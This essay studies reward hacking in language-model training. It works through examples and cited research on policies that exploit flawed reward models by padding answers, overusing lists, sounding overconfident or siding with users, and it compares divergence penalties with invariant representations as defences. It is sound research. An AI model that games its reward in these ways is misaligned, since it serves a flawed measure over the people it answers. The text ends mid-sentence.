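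Searching the data itself raises the same problem. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for surface features that predict the labels in a dataset. In RewardBench2, a more recent benchmark of human preferences, it found length and formatting cues without being told to look for them. In the safety part of the benchmark, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, which predicted the label without error wherever it appeared. But refusing is often the right response to a harmful request, and a reward model trained to ignore refusals would be a poor judge of safety. Such a search can show that a feature predicts preferences, but somebody still has to decide whether it is spurious.

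## Does the error lie outside the data or within it?

Whether a divergence penalty or feature invariance helps more depends on where the learned objective is wrong, outside the data or within it. Two worked examples, one for each kind of error, show how large the difference can be.

### A reward model that overvalues length

Suppose every answer has a quality q and a length l, both measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Under the reference policy, q and l are independent standard normal variables. The learned reward is q + 2l, but the true value is q − 0.8l, because padding wastes the reader's time.

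The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the reference policy's density by exp((q + 2l)/β). Completing the square gives

exp(−(q² + l²)/2) · exp((q + 2l)/β) ∝ exp(−[(q − 1/β)² + (l − 2/β)²]/2)

The new policy is therefore normal with the same spread, but its mean has moved from (0, 0) to (1/β, 2/β). Its divergence from the reference policy is half the squared distance moved, or 5/(2β²). The average learned reward is 5/β, and the average true value is 1/β − 0.8 · 2/β = −0.6/β. At a divergence of 2, the average learned reward is about 4.47 and the average true value is about −0.54.

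The true value is negative at every finite β, so a stronger penalty reduces the loss but cannot produce a gain. With a reward model that did not depend on length, the mean would move to (2, 0) at the same divergence, for a true gain of 2.0.

This is an extreme case. Such a reward model would pick the better of two answers from the reference policy only 43 per cent of the time, and anyone who checked it against accurate labels would notice. The table keeps the learned reward at q + 2l and the divergence at 2, and varies the true worth of length.

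| True value | Pairs ranked correctly | True gain, length rewarded | True gain, length ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| q − 0.8l | 43% | −0.54 | 2.00 |
| q − 0.4l | 53% | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| q + 0.23l | 72% | 1.31 | 2.00 |

The last row is the most realistic because its accuracy is close to that of the standard reward model Yang and colleagues tested. Penalised training now improves the policy, but by about a third less than it would if the reward model ignored length. If the true value of a unit of length is above about 0.62, the policy improves more than it would with a reward model that ignored length.

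### An objective that fails far from the data

Suppose that length affects neither the learned reward nor the true value. The learned reward is q, and the true value is q − q²/4, which rises until q = 2 and then falls. Only about 2 per cent of the reference policy's answers lie beyond that point. The straight line that best fits the true value on the policy's answers has a slope of exactly 1, so no linear reward model could do better.

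At the optimum, the average quality score is m = 1/β, the divergence is m²/2, and the true value has changed by m − m²/4.

| KL divergence | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 18 | 6 | −3.00 |

Making the reward model invariant to length changes nothing here, because its score already doesn't depend on length. Limiting the divergence to 2 stops the policy where the true gain peaks. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true gain is d(√2 − d/2), which has the same form as the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling.

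A spurious feature can make the true score rise and then fall, so this curve does not by itself show that the errors lie outside the data. Suppose the learned reward is q + 2l and the true value is q + 0.2l − 0.25l², so that a little extra length helps and a lot does harm. The true gain then peaks at 0.49, at a divergence of about 1.2, and returns to zero at 4.9. If the learned reward ignores length, the true gain at a divergence of 1.2 is 1.57 and still rising. Stopping optimisation at the peak would prevent the harm but forgo most of the possible improvement.

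### Distance without direction

In the first example, moving the mean by 2 produces the same divergence in every direction, so the learned reward alone determines the direction. The true value at this distance is highest at (1.56, −1.25), where it is 2.56, but the penalty does not favour that point.

*GARDO* (2025), which proposes a method for training diffusion models (a type of model widely used to generate images), states the point generally. For any two outputs, the optimal policy's probabilities have the ratio

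π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If the reference policy produces two outputs equally often, the learned reward alone determines which one the trained policy produces more often. In the length example, an answer at (1, 0) has a true value of 1 and an answer at (0, 1) has a true value of −0.8. The reference policy is equally likely to produce either, but at a divergence of 2 the trained policy is 2.4 times as likely to produce the worse one.

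Adjusting the penalty's strength does not solve this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that good results need either a capable reference policy or a fairly accurate reward.

### When a small divergence allows unlimited exploitation

The examples so far assume that errors follow a normal distribution or grow smoothly with distance. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when extreme errors are more common. The learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as with the sizes of financial losses.

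They prove that, if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves any chosen average reward at any chosen divergence above zero, however small. The proof moves a small probability, c/t, onto outputs whose reward exceeds a high threshold t. This raises the average reward by about c or more. The divergence it costs is roughly

(c/t) · log((c/t) / P(U > t))

The table shows this cost for c = 10 with two different tails, and includes a small correction for the probability taken from other outputs.

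| Threshold t | Probability moved | KL cost if P(U > t) = 1/t³ | KL cost if P(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the tail is heavy, raising the threshold gives the same increase in learned reward with a divergence close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence barely changes its average, so the policy gains much learned reward but almost no true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

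They also prove that if the true value V has no upper limit, and the error X is light-tailed and independent of V, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Independence matters because exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), and when X is independent of V, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V.

The length example shows how much depends on the error being independent of true value. The error there is 2.8l, which is light-tailed, but long answers also have lower true value. It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of true value either. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which true value is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors. The paper gives the limiting true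 value as 0, but it should be 1, because selection still favours the upper end of that range. Either way, the gain is limited.

Kwa and colleagues examined whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. Rewards looked approximately normal for the smaller model on 30,000 random token sequences, and for the larger model on 16,000 texts written by a language model. The larger model's rewards on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that the larger model overrated. Producing the best of these inputs 1 per cent of the time would require a divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only 0.02.

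Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely for these two models, although a stronger search might find worse inputs and other reward models may differ. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training would find them. Capping the reward rules out these policies but can introduce another error. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

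Light tails make it harder to explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error and the true value are not independent, because responses that score well by mistake tend to have features people dislike.

### Correlated proxies and χ² penalties

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require a reasonable learned objective to have a positive correlation r with the true objective over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, which serves as the reference policy. In their traffic simulator, the average speed of cars correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. A policy trained to maximise this speed makes its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

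They prove a lower bound on the true gain. Let G be the true gain and G̃ the gain in learned reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) · [G̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the trained policy from the base policy. The proof can be understood by splitting the learned reward into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². That limits how much of the learned gain can come from the remainder, and the rest must be real.

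For example, if r = 0.5 and χ² = 4, a learned gain of 1.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.34, but a learned gain of 1.6 does not guarantee any true gain.

The bound is a reason to penalise √χ² instead of KL divergence. A response that becomes e⁵ (about 148) times as probable as before adds about 5 to the KL average and about 148 to the χ² average, each weighted by how often the policy now produces it. A χ² penalty also prevents the heavy-tailed exploitation described above if the reward has finite variance. With the 1/t³ tail, moving probability 10/t beyond the threshold produces a χ² divergence of about 100t, which grows with t.

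For the same reason, the bound soon stops guaranteeing a gain. In the quality-and-length example, a KL divergence of 2 corresponds to a χ² divergence of about 54. The learned reward has risen by 2 standard deviations at that point, so the bound guarantees a gain only if the correlation r exceeds 0.96. A spurious feature lowers r, and in the original version of the example r is −0.21, so the theorem does not apply. An error outside the data can leave r high, as it does for the objective that failed beyond q = 2, which has an r of 0.94.

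The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* support using a penalty more clearly than they support choosing χ² over KL. In language-model training, the true reward (from a larger reward model) was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The 0.13 difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty (0.27), although the χ² runs were more consistent.

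The results depended more on where the experimenters measured the divergence. In a simulation of insulin treatment, they compared penalising changes in the dose chosen in each situation with penalising changes in the situations the patient reaches. A slightly lower dose each time is a small change in action, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

| Insulin simulation | True reward, thousands |
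|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 |

The two measures coincide for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but can differ for a language model that acts over many steps.

A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains the policy against a set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. This makes the policy less dependent on the errors of a single learned reward, but this method too assumes a reasonable correlation exists.

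### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

In the length example, suppose a pessimistic method uses an ensemble of three reward models, with length weights of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. Training on the lowest weight still reduces the true value, by 0.43 at a divergence of 2. Optimisation would help only if the weight were below 1.25, and all three weights are above that.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such shared errors. For each task and each of three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, using five runs of preference training from each of five separate pretraining runs (the initial training on general text). Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged once a policy had been optimised against one of them, especially between models from different pretraining runs.

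Ensembles improved best-of-n sampling for summaries. The largest single reward models had an average win rate of 85.3 per cent against the original policy, while ensembles of five reached 87.3 per cent when their members shared a pretraining run and 90 per cent when they didn't. Averaging the members' scores worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

Some exploitation persisted because every reward model in the ensemble rewarded it. Summaries roughly doubled in length and copied more from the source. In the preference data, people had only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, but optimisation greatly amplified both. For a chat assistant, the share of answers in list format rose to about half. Lists made up only about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers in the data, so a simple correlation between lists and preference can't explain that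 error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the data, so the members of an ensemble can share errors of this kind as well as errors learned from the data.

A KL penalty would do little to stop the lists. If the reference policy also wrote lists 8 per cent of the time, raising that share to 50 per cent would add only 0.61 to the divergence, as long as the answers' content otherwise stayed the same.

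Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses shared errors. Let J evaluators have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between pairs. Then

variance of the average error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

average disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The disagreement formula assumes that any constant offset in the scores for a prompt is the same for every evaluator. The values below are for five evaluators with σ² = 1.

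| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average error | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Evaluators disagree least when averaging has helped least. Adding evaluators doesn't solve this, since at ρ = 0.6 the variance stays above 0.6 however many there are. In one test, four real evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

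No rule for combining the scores can identify the shared error without further information. Suppose every evaluator mistakenly adds 2l to its score. The scores would be the same if length really were worth 2l and no evaluator had made a mistake.

Afrin and Shihab also had five evaluators choose among 32 answers from a small language model to school mathematics problems. The full ensemble selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators on average. Using the evaluators' lowest score or adding an uncertainty penalty did not clearly improve on using their mean score. The language model solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so these results are weak evidence about stronger models.

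### Replies in defence of conservatism

The simplest reply is that nobody should optimise a reward model that correlates negatively with the truth. If the correlation is positive, a small enough amount of optimisation is safe in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. This answers the original length example but not the realistic version, where the reward model is fairly accurate but the policy still loses a third of the possible gain.

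Another reply is that conservatism needn't mean a uniform distance limit. SignCert-PO, the method from Ono and colleagues, reduces an advantage more when its sign is easier to reverse. This can work when errors mainly affect responses whose advantage is easy to reverse, but an advantage due to length may not be. If the model's internal features were exactly q and l, and the group's average were zero, a good answer at (1, 0) would have an advantage of 1 and a long one at (0, 1) an advantage of 2. Both are the same distance from the average, so reversing the long answer's advantage would take twice as large a change. With ε = 0.5, the advantages become 0.5 and 1.5, which makes the bias towards length relatively stronger.

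The method in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead penalises the size of the policy gradient, which determines how training changes the policy. The penalty is meant to steer training towards regions where the expected reward is flat and the reward model should be more accurate. In the length example, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's mean is (1, 2) everywhere, so this penalty doesn't change the direction of training either. It could help where overrated responses form a sharp peak in the reward.

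The strongest reply is that a divergence penalty does not require anyone to anticipate the error. An engineer can make a reward model ignore length only after suspecting that length is a problem, or by using a method that happens to remove its influence. A divergence penalty also limits the damage from a reward model's behaviour on garbled text, where there may be no identifiable spurious feature to remove. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore treat KL penalties and better reward models as complementary.

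### Measuring which kind of error dominates

An engineer can look for errors within the data before training. This requires a sample of the reference policy's responses with trustworthy quality scores, on the same scale as the learned reward. The ratio

Cov(v, r) / Var(r)

then gives the true gain per unit of learned reward at the start of optimisation. It is −0.12 in the original length example, 0.29 in the realistic version, and 1 for the objective that fails beyond q = 2. A low ratio could also come from random noise, so the engineer should check whether the error r − v varies with features such as length. In the length example, length explains the whole error.

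The covariance formula that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived extends this test to stronger optimisation by using responses from the reference policy to forecast the true gain at any chosen β. Their estimates usually settled within a thousand samples per prompt, though more slowly when β was small. If the forecast is poor at a large β, the reward model has errors on ordinary responses. If the forecast is good but the trained policy turns out worse at the same level of learned reward, training has probably reached responses that were absent from the sample. The sample would usually miss a garbled response that occurs one time in a million.

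After training, the engineer can score the policy's responses and compare the reward model's accuracy on responses that its training data supports with its accuracy on those it doesn't. Dai and colleagues made this comparison for BSPO and found that the reward model was much less accurate on unsupported responses, which suggests a problem outside the data. The reward model also made errors on supported responses, so a spurious feature may contribute too.

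All of these tests need quality scores that don't share the reward model's errors. Random noise in those scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the evaluators, so Afrin and Shihab propose using two independent measures of quality. They subtract each measure from the evaluators' average score and compute the covariance between the two differences. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the evaluators' errors, the covariance is the variance of the evaluators' average error alone.

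Suitable measures are easiest to find where a program can check the answer. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different model families and found that their rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge was therefore a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. Even on mathematics, 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful upper limit on the evaluators' error. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

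## How much does invariance discard, and what can it hide?

Invariance works by removing information from the representation. If some of that information was useful, the learned objective can become less accurate. Invariance can also hide errors, because two inputs with the same representation always get the same prediction, however much their true values differ.

### The adaptation bound

The theory behind feature matching comes from papers that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2007 and 2010. It concerns a rule h that labels each input good or bad, and the rule's error is the share of inputs it labels wrongly. Apart from a statistical term that shrinks with more data, every rule satisfies

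target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + d + λ*

The discrepancy d is the largest difference between the two domains in how often any two available rules disagree. The joint error λ* is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule can achieve.

To see why the bound holds, let h* be the rule that achieves λ*. On the target, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That disagreement rate is at most d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two rules' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

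Matching methods reduce the first two terms but do not try to reduce λ*, because measuring it requires target labels. In offline design λ* starts out small, because the same true objective applies to measured and optimised designs, and a flexible enough rule could label both correctly. But a rule that receives only features must give designs with the same features the same label, so λ* rises if matching gives good and bad designs the same features.

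### Perfect matching with every prediction wrong

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which λ* rises from 0 to 1. The source is spread evenly over [−1, 0], where x is good if it is above −0.5. The target is spread evenly over [1, 2], where x is good if it is below 1.5. The rule "good between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no mistakes in either domain.

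Now let the feature be x + 1 on the source and x − 1 on the target. Features in both domains are then spread evenly over [0, 1], so the discrepancy is zero. On the source, features above 0.5 are good and the rest are bad, so a rule that splits them at 0.5 has no source error. In the table, the source is a dataset of measured designs and the target is the set of optimised designs.

| Design x | Origin | Feature | Prediction | Truth |
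|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | dataset | 0.2 | bad | bad |
| −0.2 | dataset | 0.8 | good | good |
| 1.2 | optimised | 0.2 | bad | good |
| 1.8 | optimised | 0.8 | good | bad |

The rule is wrong about every optimised design. No other rule based on this feature has a lower total error, because any label for a feature value is wrong in exactly one domain. The bound still holds, but λ* = 1, so it allows a target error of 1.

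An engineer would build the design at 1.8 because it has the features of a good measured design. When IOM's predictions return to the average, a bad design far from the data is predicted to be mediocre, but here it is predicted to be one of the best.

If the target's feature were 2 − x instead, the distributions would match just as well and every prediction would be right. Both versions have zero regression loss and zero matching loss, so the training objective gives no basis for choosing between them.

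*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a two-dimensional case in which dropping an input can cause the same failure. The source domain fills the upper-left and lower-right quadrants of a square, and the target domain fills the other two. Each coordinate taken alone has the same distribution in both domains, so a representation that keeps only one coordinate is perfectly invariant. Suppose the designs on the right are good. In the source these are also the lower ones, so "right" and "lower" predict equally well. In the target the good designs are the upper ones, so "lower" is always wrong, while "right" is still always correct.

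### Whether IOM's assumptions exclude the counterexample

Realisability doesn't rule it out, because the feature 2 − x satisfies that assumption even if training finds x − 1 instead. The Lipschitz condition doesn't either, because scores that change gradually can be reversed in the same way.

The continuity condition excludes the counterexample only if it requires designs with the same learned features to have nearly the same true score. In their appendix, Qi and colleagues require only that, when λ is small, the trained model stays close to some model that minimises prediction error on the dataset. The model with the feature x − 1 makes no errors on the dataset, so it meets this condition. The proof then uses φ* for both the representation that fits the true objective everywhere and one that minimises error on the dataset. These can differ in the counterexample, so the proof has a gap.

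Qi and colleagues emphasise that IOM can choose its own target domain, which helps to some extent. In the counterexample, the search would gather designs between 1.5 and 2, which the model overrates. Their features would lie between 0.5 and 1, while the dataset's features would still cover 0 to 1, so the χ² discrepancy would rise from 0 to 0.67. Training would then change the features, but it could restore the match with the feature 2(x − 1.5), which stretches those designs over the whole range. The model would still rate designs above 1.75 as good, although all of them are bad.

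The search path offers better protection. If the feature changes continuously with x, it has to fall from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1. The prediction falls with it, so gradient ascent from the dataset would not cross the gap. However, IOM keeps its particles throughout training, and some may have crossed the gap earlier, when the model still predicted an improvement there.

### A constraint on the population

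Matching constrains the share of designs with each kind of feature, but not which designs have them. If a tenth of the dataset has features that lead to a very high prediction, a perfectly matched set of 128 particles contains about 13 such designs. All 13 could be bad, and the discriminator would not detect this.

IOM's performance bound has the same limitation, since it concerns the average true score. If it guarantees an average of 53, the 13 designs with the highest predictions could all score 0 if the other 115 averaged 59. An engineer who tested all 128 would still find a design that scored at least 53, but one who built only the 13 with the highest predictions would have only designs that score 0.

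Matching features can also hide a search's success. Suppose a design is good if it scores as well as the top tenth of the dataset, and 90 per cent of the optimised designs are good. If the features have the same distribution in both populations, any rule based on them must call the same share of each population good. A rule that labels the dataset correctly calls 10 per cent good, so it mislabels at least 80 per cent of the optimised designs. Calling a different share good only moves errors from one population to the other, and the two error rates still sum to at least 0.8.

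Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this limit:

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (distance between label distributions − distance between feature distributions)²

The distances are square roots of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that lies between 0 and 1. The theorem applies when the label distance is the larger of the two. In the example it gives a minimum of only 0.27, so the simple count is more informative. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that matching features while minimising source error is fundamentally flawed when the label distributions differ. In design, these distributions are supposed to differ, because the purpose of the search is to find better designs than those in the data.

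Zhao and colleagues also tested this by matching features between collections of handwritten or photographed digits that differed in how often each digit occurred. In all four experiments, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined. Accuracy on the source kept improving, so someone who saw only that measure would have had no reason to stop training.

IOM can avoid some of this cost with a smaller λ, at the price of a weaker guarantee.

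### Features that are sometimes useful

Feature invariance similarly reduces the true gain when a feature affects value in some contexts. This example uses quality q and length l as in the earlier length example, again at a divergence of 2. The true value is q + l for the three-quarters of prompts that ask for explanations, and q − l for the rest, which ask for a short fact. The table gives the true gain under three reward models.

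| Reward model | Explanations | Short facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores length | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Rewards length by 0.5 on every prompt | 2.68 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| Adjusts the weight to the prompt | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Ignoring length loses 29 per cent of the achievable gain and is worse on average than using a single weight, although it protects the short answers. Defenders of invariance can reply that length itself has no value and that a good reward model would reward thoroughness directly. That works if the model can detect thoroughness, but otherwise length may be the best available evidence of it.

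Real reward models show this trade-off with expressions of confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) remove a bias by finding the direction in the model's features that separates, for example, confident from hedged answers, then subtracting α times the features' component along that direction. Setting α = 1 removes the component completely.

To measure the effect on confidence, they added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model preferred. A well-calibrated model should prefer high confidence on questions it can answer. The table gives the rank correlation between the preferred label and whether the model had ranked the correct answer first.

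| Reward model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Removing the direction completely doubled the first model's calibration but destroyed most of the calibration in the other two. The direction evidently contained both a general bias toward confident language and information about when confidence was justified.

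Agreement with the user was harder to separate. Even on questions they could answer unaided, all five reward models in the study preferred a user's wrong answer to the right one in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing the agreement direction did not reduce this preference without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other harm.

Earlier attempts to remove length bias seem to have overcorrected in some models. Fein and colleagues measured how often reward models chose a correct solution over an incorrect one, using both concise and padded versions of the correct solution. An older model chose the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to prevent length bias, chose it less often when it was padded, so they sometimes rejected a correct solution because it was long.

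Other methods remove much less. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its method lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest among the methods compared. Policies trained with the new reward model kept their reasoning ability and knowledge, but a change this small risks little damage to either.

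Removing a narrower set of features may do less damage to a reward model. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *SteerRM* that suppressing a reward model's activations directly makes the model worse, because the activations mix style with content. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder to suppress only the patterns linked to style. It raised accuracy on the hardest part of a benchmark by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models and preserved overall performance.

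### Exploitation can move to another feature

Making a reward model ignore one feature can increase exploitation of another. Let c be how confident an answer sounds. Suppose long answers from the reference policy usually contain more hedging, so length l and confidence c have a correlation of −0.5. Quality q is independent of both. The learned reward is q + 2l + 1.5c, and the true value is q − 0.2l − 0.8c.

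When all variables are normally distributed and β = 1, the KL-penalised optimum shifts each feature's mean by that feature's covariance with the learned reward. The table lists these shifts and the resulting change in true value.

| Learned reward | Quality | Length | Confidence | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q + 2l + 1.5c | +1 | +1.25 | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| q + 1.5c (no weight on length) | +1 | −0.75 | +1.50 | −0.05 |
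| q + 0.75l + 1.5c (uncorrelated with length) | +1 | 0 | +1.13 | +0.10 |
| q (no weight on either) | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 |

Rewarding length had restrained overconfidence, because longer answers hedged more. Without that reward, confidence rises three times as far and the policy becomes slightly worse than the reference policy. Even making the reward statistically independent of length, which is the stricter definition of invariance, does not prevent this. The full gain requires removing both length and confidence from the reward.

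In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect in training. They used GRPO to train a policy with 3 billion parameters against a reward model with 8 billion, and subtracted λ points for every hundred tokens. Raising λ from 0 to 8 cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Confidence also became a worse predictor of correctness. With no length penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the harm, not reinforcement learning itself.

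This is weaker evidence against invariant reward models than it appears. At λ = 8, the penalty subtracts 1.6 points for a 20-token hedge, so it directly discourages hedging. A reward model that ignored length would subtract nothing for those tokens. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) found that reward models trained with a causal regulariser, which discourages dependence on spurious features, did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty after one epoch of reinforcement learning. But the table above shows that exploitation can also move elsewhere when the weight on length is zero, so better training does not remove the problem in principle.

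Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether exploitation will move, even if the evaluator knows every response's true value, because the result depends on the reference policy. In the example, length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 under the reference policy, and removing the weight on length lowers the true value from +0.35 to −0.05. If they were uncorrelated, the same change would raise it from −0.60 to −0.20, even though the test responses and both reward models could be identical.

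Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. Five show the true reward falling in at least one setting. Another twelve evaluate trained policies or selected responses and report an improvement, but not what happened to other spurious features. The rest do not measure the effect on true reward under optimisation.

Tests with best-of-n sampling give mixed results. One earlier method fits a curve relating reward to length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues found that it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across responses pooled from all prompts. Yet among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now preferred shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. Subtracting the direction for length, as Fein and colleagues do, worked better. With 64 responses per prompt,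 it improved a length-adjusted win rate for four of five reward models and raised average accuracy in school mathematics from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. That gain is small, but it means removing the bias did not reduce quality.

### Can a method find the features nobody listed?

Removing several features at once makes it less likely that exploitation will shift to another feature. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, suppress neurons linked to several kinds of bias, changing less than 2 per cent of neurons. They report less sensitivity to spurious features without a loss elsewhere, whereas earlier corrections for length alone involved trade-offs. The method still requires someone to specify the biases in advance.

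Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) offer a stronger reply in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They prove that, under their assumptions about how the data arises, a method can recover the factors that determine preference without measuring the spurious ones. Lamparth and colleagues object that preference data alone cannot justify the assumptions needed to identify causes. The objection is compatible with the theorem, which is conditional, but the two groups differ on whether real comparisons satisfy its conditions.

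Invariant risk minimisation (IRM, 2019) also needs no list. It uses data from several environments, such as different groups of annotators, to find a representation on which the same predictor is best in every environment. If the preference for long answers varied between groups, length would be an unreliable predictor and IRM would remove it. If every group preferred long answers equally, IRM's objective would not favour removing length.

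IRM is also unreliable in practice. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that its usual simplified form can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems, and generalise worse than ordinary training. Even when IRM finds the right invariance, it can choose a poor predictor, and it is extremely sensitive to which examples are sampled.

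*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a case in which invariance apparently discards everything. One way of enforcing IRM's constraint gave a test loss of 0.69 on all three classification tasks. This is ln 2, the loss of a model that always gives two classes equal probability. Ordinary training did worse, with test losses of 1.16, 1.44 and 0.73, because it relied on correlations that no longer held in the test data. Another way of enforcing the same constraint reached 0.51, 0.69 and 0.47, so the training procedure, rather than the constraint itself, was responsible for much of the discarded information.

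### Experiments that would settle the dispute

For reward models, the decisive experiment would plant two features in the preference data without identifying either to the method. One would never affect true value, and the other would improve answers to half of the prompts. Experimenters would train three reward models on the same comparisons: a standard one, one with a length penalty and one with an invariant representation. They would then optimise policies against each model at several strengths, starting from at least two unrelated reference policies, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend.

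The experiment would measure the true value of the policies' responses, their use of both planted features, and their length, confidence and sycophancy. Defenders of invariance would have a strong case if the policy trained with the invariant reward model kept using the helpful feature where it helped, ignored the useless one and did not become more overconfident. If it stopped using the helpful feature, that would show that invariance discards too much. If it used the useless feature more or was more overconfident than the policy trained with the standard reward model, that would show that exploitation had shifted to those behaviours.

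Such a test can only rule out movement to features that somebody measures. Beigi and colleagues' method for recovering a reward from a trained policy could widen the search. Experimenters could apply it to the policies trained with the standard and invariant reward models, then look for patterns that contribute more to the reward recovered from the policy trained with the invariant model.

A robot task with a simulator would suit a test of matching invariance, because experimenters can measure the true score of every optimised design after training. For each design, they would find the measured design with the most similar features and compare the two true scores. If the scores agreed, the features would have kept the relevant information. If the features were similar but the scores were very different, the representation would have made the kind of error shown in the counterexample. Repeating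 the comparison at several values of λ would show whether matching causes the disagreement, since a network trained by regression alone can also give different designs similar features.

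## What direct comparisons show

In 2022 Qi and colleagues directly compared invariant representations (IOM) with conservatism (COMs) on four Design-Bench tasks. The table gives the average score of the best design among 128, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Task | IOM | COMs | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.504 ± 0.040 | 0.439 ± 0.033 | 0.065 | 0.023 |
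| Ant robot body | 0.977 ± 0.009 | 0.944 ± 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.949 ± 0.010 | 0.949 ± 0.015 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Hopping-robot controller | 2.444 ± 0.080 | 2.056 ± 0.314 | 0.388 | 0.145 |

The last column estimates how far the gap could be off by chance. With standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and five runs of each method, it equals

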